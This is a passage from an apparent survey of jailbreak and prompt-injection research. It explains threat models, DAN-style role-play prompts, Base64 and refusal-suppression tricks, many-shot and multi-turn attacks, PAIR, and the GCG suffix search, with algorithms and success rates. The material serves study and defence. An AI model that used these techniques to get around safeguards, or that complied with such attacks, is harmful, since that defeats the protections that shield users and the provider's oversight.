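A distance limit could still make sense if attackers had to avoid notice, but a user attempting a jailbreak does not. In their 2023 study of chat models, Carlini and colleagues instead describe a limit on which part of the input the attacker controls. The user can write anything in their own message, but cannot change the earlier conversation or the markers that the chat software adds to separate one speaker from the next.

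The provider may also filter out text that looks like gibberish. A user then has a reason to write fluently, but still no reason to stay close to any particular text.

Stealth is most likely to matter in prompt injection. If someone reads an email before asking an assistant to summarise it, an obvious command to the assistant could give the attack away. If the assistant works through an inbox unattended, there may be no one to notice. An attacker who has to deceive a reader needs what the 2018 critique calls a non-suspicious input, rather than an indistinguishable one, because the attacker writes the email and it only has to look ordinary.

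Rando and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as unbounded too. Attackers can embed instructions in harmless-looking text or steer a model gradually over several turns. Most of the attacks they describe are handwritten and openly tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions. This suggests that stealth is often unnecessary, though they cite no count of real incidents. Success is easier to define than for jailbreaks, because a researcher can check whether the assistant sent an unauthorized email, but it is hard to specify which inputs to test.

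An attacker who can retrain the model makes any limit on the input irrelevant. Some developers have tried to build models that resist retraining. Rando and colleagues point out that testing these models means searching over changes to the weights, which often have about a thousand times as many dimensions as the input, and that the tester has more settings to get wrong. A researcher could cap the distance between the old and new weights, but a real attacker would have no reason to respect that cap, because they need only the harmful information and can accept damage to the model's other abilities.

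### Counting edits, swapping synonyms and limiting length

Before chatbots, researchers attacked models that classified documents or judged whether a review was positive. A limit could still serve both of its purposes there, because each text had a correct label. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. It is easy to compute but a poor guide to meaning. Adding "not" to "the film was good" is a single word-level edit, yet it reverses the review. A synonym limit permits only replacements with similar meanings. This protects the label better, as long as the words are interchangeable in that sentence, but it excludes any attack that restructures the text.

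Neither measure separates dangerous jailbreaks from harmless rewording. Schwinn and colleagues cite 2024 findings that putting a harmful request in the past tense, or phrasing it politely, was enough to jailbreak most leading models of the time. Changing the tense may take only a few edits, but a role-play or long conversation can also jailbreak a model while sharing almost no words with the original request.

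Another option is to limit the number of tokens that the attacker controls. When Carlini and colleagues tested earlier attack methods in 2023, they allowed changes to at most 30 tokens. The limit is simple to enforce and makes search methods easier to compare, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the attacker can still choose from about 10¹³⁵ different 30-token strings.

The position of an attacker's tokens can matter more than their number. ARCA, a search method, made the chat model LLaMA produce a chosen toxic text in 2% of cases when the 30 attack tokens came before the user's question, and in 61% when they came after it. A length limit also excludes attacks that use long conversations, which are among those that worry developers.

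### Limiting how unusual the text may be

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the probability that the model gives each token, averaged geometrically over the text. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose has much lower perplexity than random strings, so a maximum perplexity rules out the unreadable suffixes that some searches produce, but it doesn't rule out a fluently written pretext for a harmful request.

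Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, made this into a common set of rules for comparing attacks. They objected to using a neural network as the measure, because each network gives different values, costs a lot to run and is itself open to adversarial examples. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens instead, in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. Their rule works as follows:

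1. For each token w in the input, take the token v before it and estimate P(w | v) as the number of times the pair "v w" occurs in the collection, divided by the number of times v occurs. Add one to the count of every pair, so that unseen pairs do not get a probability of zero.
2. Slide a window of eight tokens along the input. Each window contains seven pairs.
3. Compute the window's perplexity, (∏ 1/P(w | v))^(1/7), from those seven pairs.
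4. Reject the input if the perplexity of a window reaches 38,276.

The researchers chose this threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. It is generous, since a window passes if the typical pair in it has a probability above about 1 in 38,000. The attacker gets one message and cannot change the developer's safety instructions to the model. The researchers report each success rate with the amount of computation the attack took, measured in floating-point operations, which does not depend on the attacker's hardware.

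They tested five attacks with 300 harmful requests on ten open models from 2023 and 2024. Each attack ran once in its original form, without the filter, and once in a version adapted to pass it. These are the average success rates:

| Attack | How it builds the input | Original, no filter | Adapted, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Fixed template plus a suffix found by random search | 89% | 82% |
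| GCG | Suffix found with the help of gradients | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Text placed before the request, revised with another language model | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Another language model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Suffix that extends the request with likely tokens | 10% | 10% |

The filter stopped the original versions of PRS and GCG almost completely. The adapted versions still did better than the three attacks designed to produce fluent text. A researcher who had tested only the original versions would have concluded that unreadable suffixes were impractical. The models are small and old by now, so the comparison between attacks is more useful than the percentages.

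*A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, an earlier workshop version, reported that even the best adapted attacks struggled to exceed 40% success against safety-tuned models. In the 2025 paper, adapted PRS reached 96% on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Boreiko and colleagues say their first adaptations were weaker and that they improved PRS after talking to its designers, which probably explains much of the difference. A precise limit makes results comparable, but researchers cannot use it to determine whether they have found the strongest attack it allows.

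In a test on Llama 2 7B with 50 requests, adapted PRS succeeded 62% of the time whether the filter counted token pairs or used the model's own perplexity. It needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the second filter, a difference that success rates alone don't show. Boreiko and colleagues warn that a filter of this second kind can look secure merely because researchers run out of computing power.

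The limit also gives inconsistent results across languages. The filter rejected only one of the 300 requests in English, but when the researchers translated them, it rejected 69% in Finnish, 38% in French and none in Chinese. Translating a plain question into Finnish doesn't make it an attack, but the rule measures how common its token pairs are in one text collection.

More importantly, this limit does only one of the two jobs that the Lp limit did. It restricts the attacker but doesn't settle whether an output is harmful, so the researchers still needed another language model as a judge. They say that a judge able to detect every jailbreak would effectively solve the jailbreak problem. Tramèr's proof about distances and perfect classifiers had a similar implication.

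### A harder problem or a more realistic one

Rando and colleagues think the loss of a natural limit has made measurement worse. They examine six areas of research on attacks against language models, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and the removal of dangerous knowledge, and find that it is hard to set limits on the attacker in five of them. The exception is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn whether a model was trained on a particular text.

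They also report the opposite reading, that the field has at last taken on real security problems. Researchers mostly chose to study attackers without artificial limits, as critics had wanted in 2018, rather than invent a new toy problem such as jailbreaks with a fixed-length prefix or a bounded number of changes to a sentence.

The record supports both readings. Boreiko and colleagues found that papers on jailbreaks reported different combinations of fluency, number of queries, running time and length, which made the attacks hard to compare. They also think that agreement on the Lp limit for images brought progress on robustness but held back work on other threat models. Dropping the limit removed a poor description of attackers, but it also removed a good way to measure attacks, and researchers have yet to agree on another.

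### Simplifying the goal instead of the input

Schwinn and colleagues propose another way to recover automatic scoring, by leaving the attacker's text unrestricted and making the goal simple enough for a program to check. For example, a researcher could test only whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Or they could measure how much an attack raises the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing, without judging the rest of the answer.

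Schwinn and colleagues' most carefully controlled example is a model trained to withhold a key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. The researcher who trained it knows that a successful input exists, so if a search fails, the search was too weak. With an ordinary chat model, a failed attack could mean that either the model is robust or the attack is weak. Schwinn and colleagues believe that automated attacks on language models fail mainly because of weak search methods, and that researchers can improve those methods without first agreeing on what counts as harmful.

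They offer this as a complement to realistic tests, and they also give the arguments against it. Real attackers face a whole system that includes input and output filters and user monitoring, so progress on one simplified model may give false confidence, as it did with Lp defences. Models also improve so quickly that a solution to a narrow problem may soon be obsolete.

The past-tense and politeness jailbreaks are the strongest evidence on their list, because people found them and automated attacks had not. A better search for hidden triggers would help researchers find strange strings that a model responds to, but it would not necessarily have led anyone to try changing a request to the past tense.

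## Jailbreaks written by people in ordinary language

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, users were jailbreaking it simply by writing to it, and most of their tricks required no knowledge of machine learning. The semantic jailbreaks that users found, and the ones that researchers later built on the same ideas, exploit five things:

- Role and fiction: the user asks the model to play a character who has no rules, or to put the forbidden content into a story.
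- Pretexts and persuasion: the user gives a reason to answer, such as research, teaching, an emergency or the approval of some authority.
- Encodings and rare languages: the user writes the request in a cipher, a computer encoding or a language with little training text.
- Many turns: the user opens with harmless questions and works towards the real one over a conversation.
- Many examples: the user fills a long input with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a new question at the end.

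Many successful jailbreaks mix several of these.

### Jailbreaks collected in public

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two public datasets. Users had marked 1,405 as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one, so the researchers concluded that most of the writers were amateurs. A few were more persistent, including a Discord user who refined and posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days.

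The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt. The researchers used edit distance to group the jailbreaks into 131 families of similar texts. In the earliest large family, from January 2023, users told ChatGPT to become "DAN" ("do anything now"), a character not bound by OpenAI's rules. Later families added a fake developer mode, a fictional world or a second character who contradicts the first. Many resembled the harmless role-playing games that other users were sharing, so they are hard to filter by topic.

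Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its release, answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. It answered 69% with an average jailbreak, an increase of 28 percentage points, and 99.8% with the best one. The rate without a jailbreak was high because the questions covered legal advice and political lobbying as well as malware and physical harm.

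These prompts also transferred to other models. People wrote most of them for ChatGPT, but the most effective prompt for each model succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 95% of the time on Vicuna, an open model.

After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But changing 5% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 78%, and changing 10% raised it to 86%. Small edits helped attackers here, but the attackers started from a known attack that OpenAI had partly blocked rather than from a harmless input.

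### Two proposed causes

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the best-known explanation of why refusal training fails. They proposed two causes and designed new attacks to test each.

The first is competing objectives. An attacker can write a prompt that sets a model's training to predict text and follow instructions against its training to refuse. One such attack asks the model to begin its answer with a phrase of cheerful agreement. Wei and colleagues think it works in two steps:

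1. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model produces the phrase.
2. In the text from which the model learned to write, a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening. The most probable continuation is an answer.

A related attack lists rules of style that rule out the usual wording of a refusal, such as apologies and disclaimers.

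The second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from an enormous and varied collection of text, while its refusal training uses a much smaller one. It therefore acquires abilities that the refusal training never covered. For instance, GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits, but its developers had probably never trained it to refuse a request written that way. Ciphers, translation and splitting a sensitive word into pieces exploit the same gap.

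Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including a plain request as a control, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The researchers read every answer themselves and counted an attack as successful if the model gave an on-topic response, whether or not the content was accurate. These are some of the success rates:

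| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Opening phrase of agreement | 22% | 0% |
| Control: a neutral greeting as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Rules that exclude refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Control: the same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Popular role-play from a jailbreak website | 75% | 0% |
| Strongest combination of methods | 94% | 81% |
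| At least one of 28 attacks works | 100% | 100% |

The controls show that the wording matters, though the counts are small. On GPT-4, the opening phrase succeeded on seven requests and the neutral greeting on two, while on Claude there was no difference. The evidence for the style rules is stronger, because reversing them reduced the successes to zero on both models. The combinations also worked on a second set of 317 requests that the researchers had not seen when designing the attacks. At least one of the three best attacks succeeded on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

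Claude's results suggest that training a model against one kind of attack can block that kind while leaving it vulnerable to others. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed. Claude even refused a harmless request inside the same role-play. But it was still vulnerable to encoded requests and to combinations of attacks.

The best evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model, which could not follow Base64. The Base64 attack worked on 34% of requests with GPT-4 but only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly gave confused answers. The role-play, by contrast, succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 resisted the role-play better, but its ability to follow Base64 made it more vulnerable to the encoded requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data alone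 would not solve the problem. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot read Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it.

The evidence for this was only indirect, because neither company had published its training data. The two causes also overlap. A role-play may succeed because the instruction to stay in character outweighs the training to refuse, or because the refusal training included no such character, and researchers can't tell which from success rates alone. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers don't understand well enough why safeguards fail. Other researchers have since looked for evidence inside the models.

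### Attacks over many turns

Developers often do refusal training on short conversations, so long ones may be another gap. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired red-teamers to exploit this gap. These red-teamers were more experienced than the amateurs whose jailbreaks Shen and colleagues collected, and most had tested at least three leading language models before the models were released.

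The red-teamers could only use a chat window. Each had 30 minutes per request, and up to three people tried each one independently. A human reviewer and then GPT-4o had to agree that an attack had worked. The targets were versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B with three different defences. RR interferes with the model's internal activations when content turns harmful, LAT trains the model against attacks on those activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer. These are the success rates on 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set:

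| Defence | People | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

People also broke CYGNET, a commercial defence, on 70.4% of the requests. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for the usual automated attacks, though possibly with different settings. A successful attack by a person took between 13 and 17 minutes on average.

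Some of the attackers' comments explain the gap. RR tended to produce gibberish when certain words came up, so the attackers introduced new names for those things during the conversation and used them instead. An automated attack that sends only a single message cannot build up substitute terms over a conversation. One red-teamer added that ordinary medical questions could also trigger gibberish, a problem that attack success rates do not measure.

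The comparison changes two things at once, since the attackers were human and had many turns, while all six automated attacks had only one. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, but nobody tested how often the red-teamers would succeed with a single message. Li and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a direct comparison, and note that people cost far more than software. The results do show that a defence that holds automated attacks to success rates below 10% could fail most of the time against a skilled person. People outperformed automated search again in 2025 tests of newer defences.

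### Many examples and a scaling law

Over the course of 2023, the longest inputs that models could accept grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to millions. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that this made possible:

1. Collect hundreds of harmful questions, each with a compliant answer. A person could write them, but the researchers had a model without refusal training do it.
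2. Shuffle the pairs and format them as one long conversation between a user and an assistant.
3. Add the real question at the end and send everything as a single input.

On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, five such examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. About 128 were enough to make GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B give the unwanted answers to a set of personality questions. A mixture of examples on every topic except deception elicited deceptive content, though examples about discrimination alone did not. An attacker therefore doesn't need to already have the kind of answer they want.

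The effect follows a simple formula. Let n be the number of examples and P the probability that the model gives the harmful answer. Then, on average over many questions,

−log P = C · n^(−α) + K

The left side is the cross-entropy loss of the harmful answer, so a lower value means a more effective attack. C sets the initial difficulty, α sets how quickly the loss falls as examples are added, and K is the loss's lower limit. When K is zero, the relation is a straight line on a log-log plot.

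With K at zero, reducing the loss to a level L takes n = (C/L)^(1/α) examples, so a defence has to raise C or lower α. If α were 0.5, doubling C would force the attacker to use four times as many examples, which would be an obstacle only if the input could not hold that many. Lowering α towards zero would make extra examples useless.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training and training aimed at this attack raised C but left α almost unchanged. After the training, short attacks failed and long ones needed more examples to succeed. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α on many tasks, so they needed fewer examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a newer model from another company.

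As the number of examples grew, performance on harmless tasks improved according to the same kind of law. This suggests that the attack uses in-context learning, the model's ordinary ability to pick up a pattern from its input, and that removing this ability could damage something users value. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) notes that a shorter maximum input would prevent the attack entirely but would also stop users from submitting long documents. In one test, adding written warnings before and after the user's text cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% without retraining, though Anil and colleagues had not yet measured how the warnings affected ordinary use.

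### Models that write the jailbreaks

Handwritten jailbreaks take time and imagination, so researchers soon handed the writing to another language model. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, which works as a loop:

1. An attacker model receives the harmful goal and a strategy, which may be a logical appeal, an appeal to authority or a role-play. It writes a prompt.
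2. The target model answers.
3. A judge model decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak.
4. If it does not, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new version.

PAIR ran 30 of these loops in parallel for up to three rounds each, or at most 90 queries per request. Across 100 requests, it succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna, 73% on Google's Gemini Pro and 48% on GPT-4. On Vicuna it needed an average of ten queries per success, while a gradient-guided search for adversarial suffixes used about 256,000 and succeeded 56% of the time. Ten popular templates from a jailbreak website averaged 3% on GPT-4, although a fixed template cannot adjust to each request as PAIR does. PAIR's success rate was only 4% on Llama 2, and 3% and 0% on two versions of Claude.

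Prompts that had worked on Vicuna also worked 27% of the time on GPT-4, compared with 4% for the suffixes. Chao and colleagues attribute this largely to the prompts being readable. But the suffixes transferred slightly better to GPT-3.5, at 57% compared with 52% for the prompts.

PAIR reproduced the style of human jailbreaks more closely than their success rate. In Li and colleagues' tests, it was the strongest of the six automated attacks on the RR and LAT defenses, but it succeeded less than 6% of the time against each. One reason may be that each prompt starts a new conversation with the target, so PAIR cannot lead it step by step, even though the attacker model has access to its earlier attempts.

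Later methods automated other tricks that people had used. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and hides it in a task such as completing code or filling in a form, and CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and supplies instructions for decrypting it. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 participants with varied expertise wrote jailbreaks, then used the findings to build a prototype that generates jailbreaks automatically.

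All the success rates above were measured on models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often these attacks work on the models of 2026. Researchers still use the explanations for why the attacks work. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returns to mismatched generalisation and tests whether techniques that a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, as Wei and colleagues' combinations did in 2023.

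### The resemblance to spam, and what is new

None of these attacks fits within an Lp limit, but the 2018 critique had described similar attackers, spammers who start with a message to deliver rather than an existing input. The jailbreak writers on Reddit and Discord worked the same way, and some kept their prompts off public websites so that developers would not notice them.

Spammers sent advertisements as images because people could read them but text-only filters could not detect them. Encoding a jailbreak prompt in Base64 exploits a similar gap between what the safeguard covers and what the reader understands. However, a spam filter is separate from the reader, so the message has to be legible only to a human. In a jailbreak without outside filters, the model is both the filter and the reader, so the attacker needs a form that the model can decode but that its refusal training does not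 cover. Base64 failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the model could not decode it well enough.

The planned contest for unrestricted adversarial examples also came close, since it accepted any image, but its attackers had to make a model mistake a bird for a bicycle or the reverse. A jailbroken model may understand the question and answer it correctly, and its only error is answering at all. Wei and colleagues likewise distinguish jailbreaks, which bring out unsafe abilities, from most earlier attacks, which caused mistakes. Chen and colleagues relay an argument that jailbreaks are inevitable because they are a form of hallucination, the production of false content. That argument fits poorly with jailbreaks that are dangerous because the answer is true.

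Attacks that work by giving the model instructions have no real precedent in image or spam research. Image classifiers and spam filters don't follow instructions in their inputs. The reasons, roles and rules that a user adds to a request can all affect a chat model's answer, so an attacker can try to persuade the model, for example, to value helpfulness over caution. Persuasion isn't the only method, since the many-shot attack gives the model examples without reasons.

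Instructions are also easy to reuse. Each user who fooled the Not Hotdog app had found a picture that worked on one classifier, whereas a role-play template works with hundreds of different questions. Shen and colleagues found that the best templates worked on several companies' models. Goodfellow's standard in 2018 was how easily an attacker can find, repeat and transfer errors. By that standard, the jailbreaks that amateurs wrote without any computation in 2023 were a serious weakness.

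## Gradient-based search, from pixels to tokens

People on Reddit and Discord found the jailbreaks they shared by trial and error. Researchers who had worked on images knew how to search more systematically, by computing a gradient and following it. But they could not change text in small steps, as they had changed pixel values. From 2017 to 2023, researchers found ways around this, each building on earlier ones, until they could jailbreak chat models automatically.

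### Predicting the effect of one swap

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned during training. Every later calculation is smooth enough to have a gradient, so an attacker can calculate how a small change to an embedding would affect the loss. Here the loss measures how improbable the attacker's chosen output is, so the attacker wants to lower it.

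Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers. The current token has the embedding e = (0.2, 0.5), and the gradient of the loss at that point is (−1.0, 0.5). If another token with embedding e′ takes its place, the predicted change in the loss is

(e′ − e) · ∇L

- For a token at (0.6, 0.1), the difference is (0.4, −0.4), and the prediction is −1.0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.6.
- For a token at (0.1, 0.9), the difference is (−0.1, 0.4), and the prediction is −1.0 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.3.

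The attacker would prefer the token at (0.6, 0.1). A single gradient is enough to rank the whole vocabulary this way.

The prediction can still be wrong, because the gradient gives the slope only at the current embedding. Suppose the loss also curves upwards, adding 2.5 times the squared distance moved. The preferred token is about 0.57 away, so the curve adds 2.5 × 0.32 = 0.8. The true change is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, and the recommended swap makes the attack worse. An attacker changing pixels could move a hundredth of the way, where the predicted change is −0.006 and the curve adds only 0.00008, and then compute a new gradient, but an attacker changing tokens has to jump the whole distance. Later methods therefore use the gradient only to pick promising candidates, then run the model on each one to measure its real loss.

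### From HotFlip to ARCA

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applied this kind of estimate to a classifier that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. The method ranked every possible character change in a story using one run of the model and one gradient computation. To combine changes, it kept the ten most promising partial attacks at each step, altering at most 10% of the characters. For more than 90% of the stories, it made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. The changes lowered human readers' median accuracy only slightly, from 87.5% to 85.7%.

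The same idea worked poorly on a word-level classifier of film reviews, because a swap had to preserve the review's meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, among other conditions. Under these rules, they found successful attacks on only 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly, 41 in total.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) added new tokens to the original text instead of changing it. They searched for a trigger, a short sequence that would cause a chosen output when added to any text. To find one, they averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs and scored possible swaps with the formula above. Three unrelated words placed before positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another trigger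 made GPT-2, an early language model, write racist text in response to harmless inputs. They found this trigger on a version with 117 million parameters, and it also worked on one with 345 million. They also tried projected gradient descent, but the swap formula converged faster.

The next step came from research unrelated to attacks. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) searched for prompts that would draw out correct answers, to find out what language models had already learned. Their program used the gradient to shortlist tokens, ran the model on each and kept the best. The resulting prompts could look like gibberish, but on film reviews the model RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with an automatic prompt, compared with 85.2% with a handwritten one.

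*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA, which searches for a prompt and an output together to uncover failures before a model's release. ARCA also deals more directly with the problem of distance. It averages the slopes at several random tokens, rather than relying on the slope at the current token, and then measures the real loss of the best candidates. It found hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2 to make toxic statements about celebrities. Prompts found on GPT-2 often caused similar failures in the larger GPT-3.

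### Text attacks fail and image attacks succeed

GPT-2 had no refusal training. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested whether these searches could also break a chat model with such training. They compared ARCA with GBDA, which treats each position in the prompt as an adjustable mixture of tokens. The attacks had to make a model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens in the middle of a harmless conversation. ARCA's best success rate was 84% on GPT-2 but only 8% on Vicuna, whose training discouraged such output. GBDA's rates were 16% and 1%.

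Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built tests on GPT-2 for which they knew that a solution existed:

1. They took a piece of text from Wikipedia that the model almost always continues in the same way. After "Barack", for example, it nearly always writes "Obama".
2. They put many different token sequences in front of it and recorded what the model wrote next. If the text reads "The first name [Barack", the model is likely to close the bracket instead.
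3. They chose a rare continuation as the target, one with a probability of about one in a million.
4. They asked each attack to find any sequence, of the same length, that produced the target.

Brute force had already found an answer to every test, so any score below 100% was the fault of the attack. The researchers then made the tests easier by letting the attacks use more tokens than brute force had needed:

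| Tokens allowed, relative to the known solution | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

The experiment used only GPT-2 because brute force required too much compute on larger models. But if attacks miss most of the known solutions on an easy model, their failure on a harder one doesn't show that it is safe.

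Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that read both images and text. These models convert an image into vectors, which enter the language model much as token embeddings do. They started from random pixels and ran projected gradient descent for up to 500 steps to make the model's reply begin with a harmful phrase. The attack worked 100% of the time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. The changes to the images were small, with an average L2 size between 0.86 and 3.91, although the attack did not require them to be.

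Mini GPT-4 passes its image vectors to Vicuna, the same language model that the text attacks had barely affected. The right vectors could evidently push Vicuna into harmful output, so its resistance to the text attacks was weak evidence that its training had made it robust. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since an image gives an attacker far more values to adjust than 30 tokens do. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better search over text might succeed against models trained to refuse.

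### Greedy coordinate gradient

A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the better search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which finds adversarial suffixes. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr took part in both studies. Zico Kolter, another member of the GCG team, had worked on adversarial attacks for years. In a talk that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) joked that he had been pulled back into the field just when he thought he was finally out.

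GCG minimises the loss

L = −log p(target | request + suffix)

GCG searches for tokens that make the model likely to open its reply by agreeing to help and restating the request. People had already tried asking for such an opening in plain words, with limited success, as Wei and colleagues found. Zou and colleagues chose this target because a complete harmful answer would tie the search to one request and one of many possible wordings. A single word of agreement would be too little, because the suffix could produce it by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

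The search runs as follows:

1. Put 20 arbitrary tokens after the request.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every token in the suffix. At each of the 20 positions, list the 256 replacements with the largest predicted fall in the loss.
3. Draw 512 candidates at random from these lists. Each candidate changes one token.
4. Run the model on every candidate and measure its real loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and return to step 2. Stop after 500 rounds.

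With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single swaps in each round. The program uses the gradient to narrow these to 5,120, then measures the loss for a tenth of them. To find one suffix that works on many requests, it sums the gradients and losses across 25 requests. It starts with one and adds another only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones.

Zou and colleagues gave AutoPrompt's search the same objective and the same number of candidates. These are the success rates on two open models of 2023:

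| Task | Search | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an exact harmful string | GCG | 88% | 57% |
| | AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| Answer one request, with a suffix made for it | GCG | 99% | 56% |
| | AutoPrompt | 95% | 45% |
| Answer 100 new requests, with a single suffix | GCG | 98% | 84% |
| | AutoPrompt | 98% | 35% |

GBDA and a similar method called PEZ produced no exact strings at all, and never exceeded 11% on the other tasks.

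These results confirmed the conjecture for Vicuna and Llama 2. They also showed that success depends heavily on details of the search. AutoPrompt picks one position in each round and tries replacements only there, while GCG draws candidates from every position. Zou and colleagues called this a seemingly minor change, yet it raised the success rate for eliciting exact strings from Llama 2 from 3% to 57%.

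The Llama 2 column also shows an odd pattern, in which one shared suffix worked on 84% of requests that weren't used to find it, but suffixes optimized for individual requests worked on only 56%. The two sets of requests differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the individual searches failed even though a working suffix existed.

Zou and colleagues wondered why nobody had done this earlier, since all the components were available. They guessed that researchers were used to attacking text classifiers, where the altered text has to keep its original class. A string of junk proves little against a classifier, so few people looked for one. If that guess is right, a habit inherited from research on bounded perturbations delayed the discovery. That habit can't be the whole explanation, because Carlini and colleagues had dropped the requirement to keep the original class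 a month earlier and their searches still failed.

### The cost compared with an image attack

A full GCG run tests 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in total, and also computes 500 gradients. The image attack on Mini GPT-4 needed at most 500 gradient steps and tested no candidates. GCG therefore ran the model about 500 times as often to choose 20 tokens, and it succeeded less consistently. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reports that 500 rounds of GCG took about 12 hours on two A100 GPUs, then high-end processors. An attacker who finds a universal suffix can reuse it for many requests, but a researcher testing a defence may have to repeat the search for each version of the model.

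Attacks on text take more computation than attacks on images because the gradient is a less reliable guide. With an image, the attacker can use it to take a small step with some confidence that the loss will fall. With text, it gives a list of candidate changes, many of them bad. The basic method is the same for language models: the attacker chooses an output, writes down a loss and uses the gradient to reduce it, but relies more on trial and error.

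### Do suffixes transfer to other models?

GCG needs a model's weights, which most companies keep private. Zou and colleagues therefore optimised suffixes on Vicuna, and on Vicuna together with Guanaco, another open model, and tried them on commercial models. They used 388 new requests:

| Model (2023) | Plain request | One suffix | At least one of four suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
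| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

(The figures for PaLM 2 are generous, because an attack counted as successful if any of eight answers complied.)

These rates were high for suffixes built without any access to the targets, but they varied widely. Vicuna had learned partly from ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues suspected that this made GPT-3.5 unusually easy to attack. In image research, attacks had long transferred better between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. Claude's chat website also seemed to screen messages before the model saw them. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that still failed on GPT-3.5, using ordinary language, and nearly all of them then worked.

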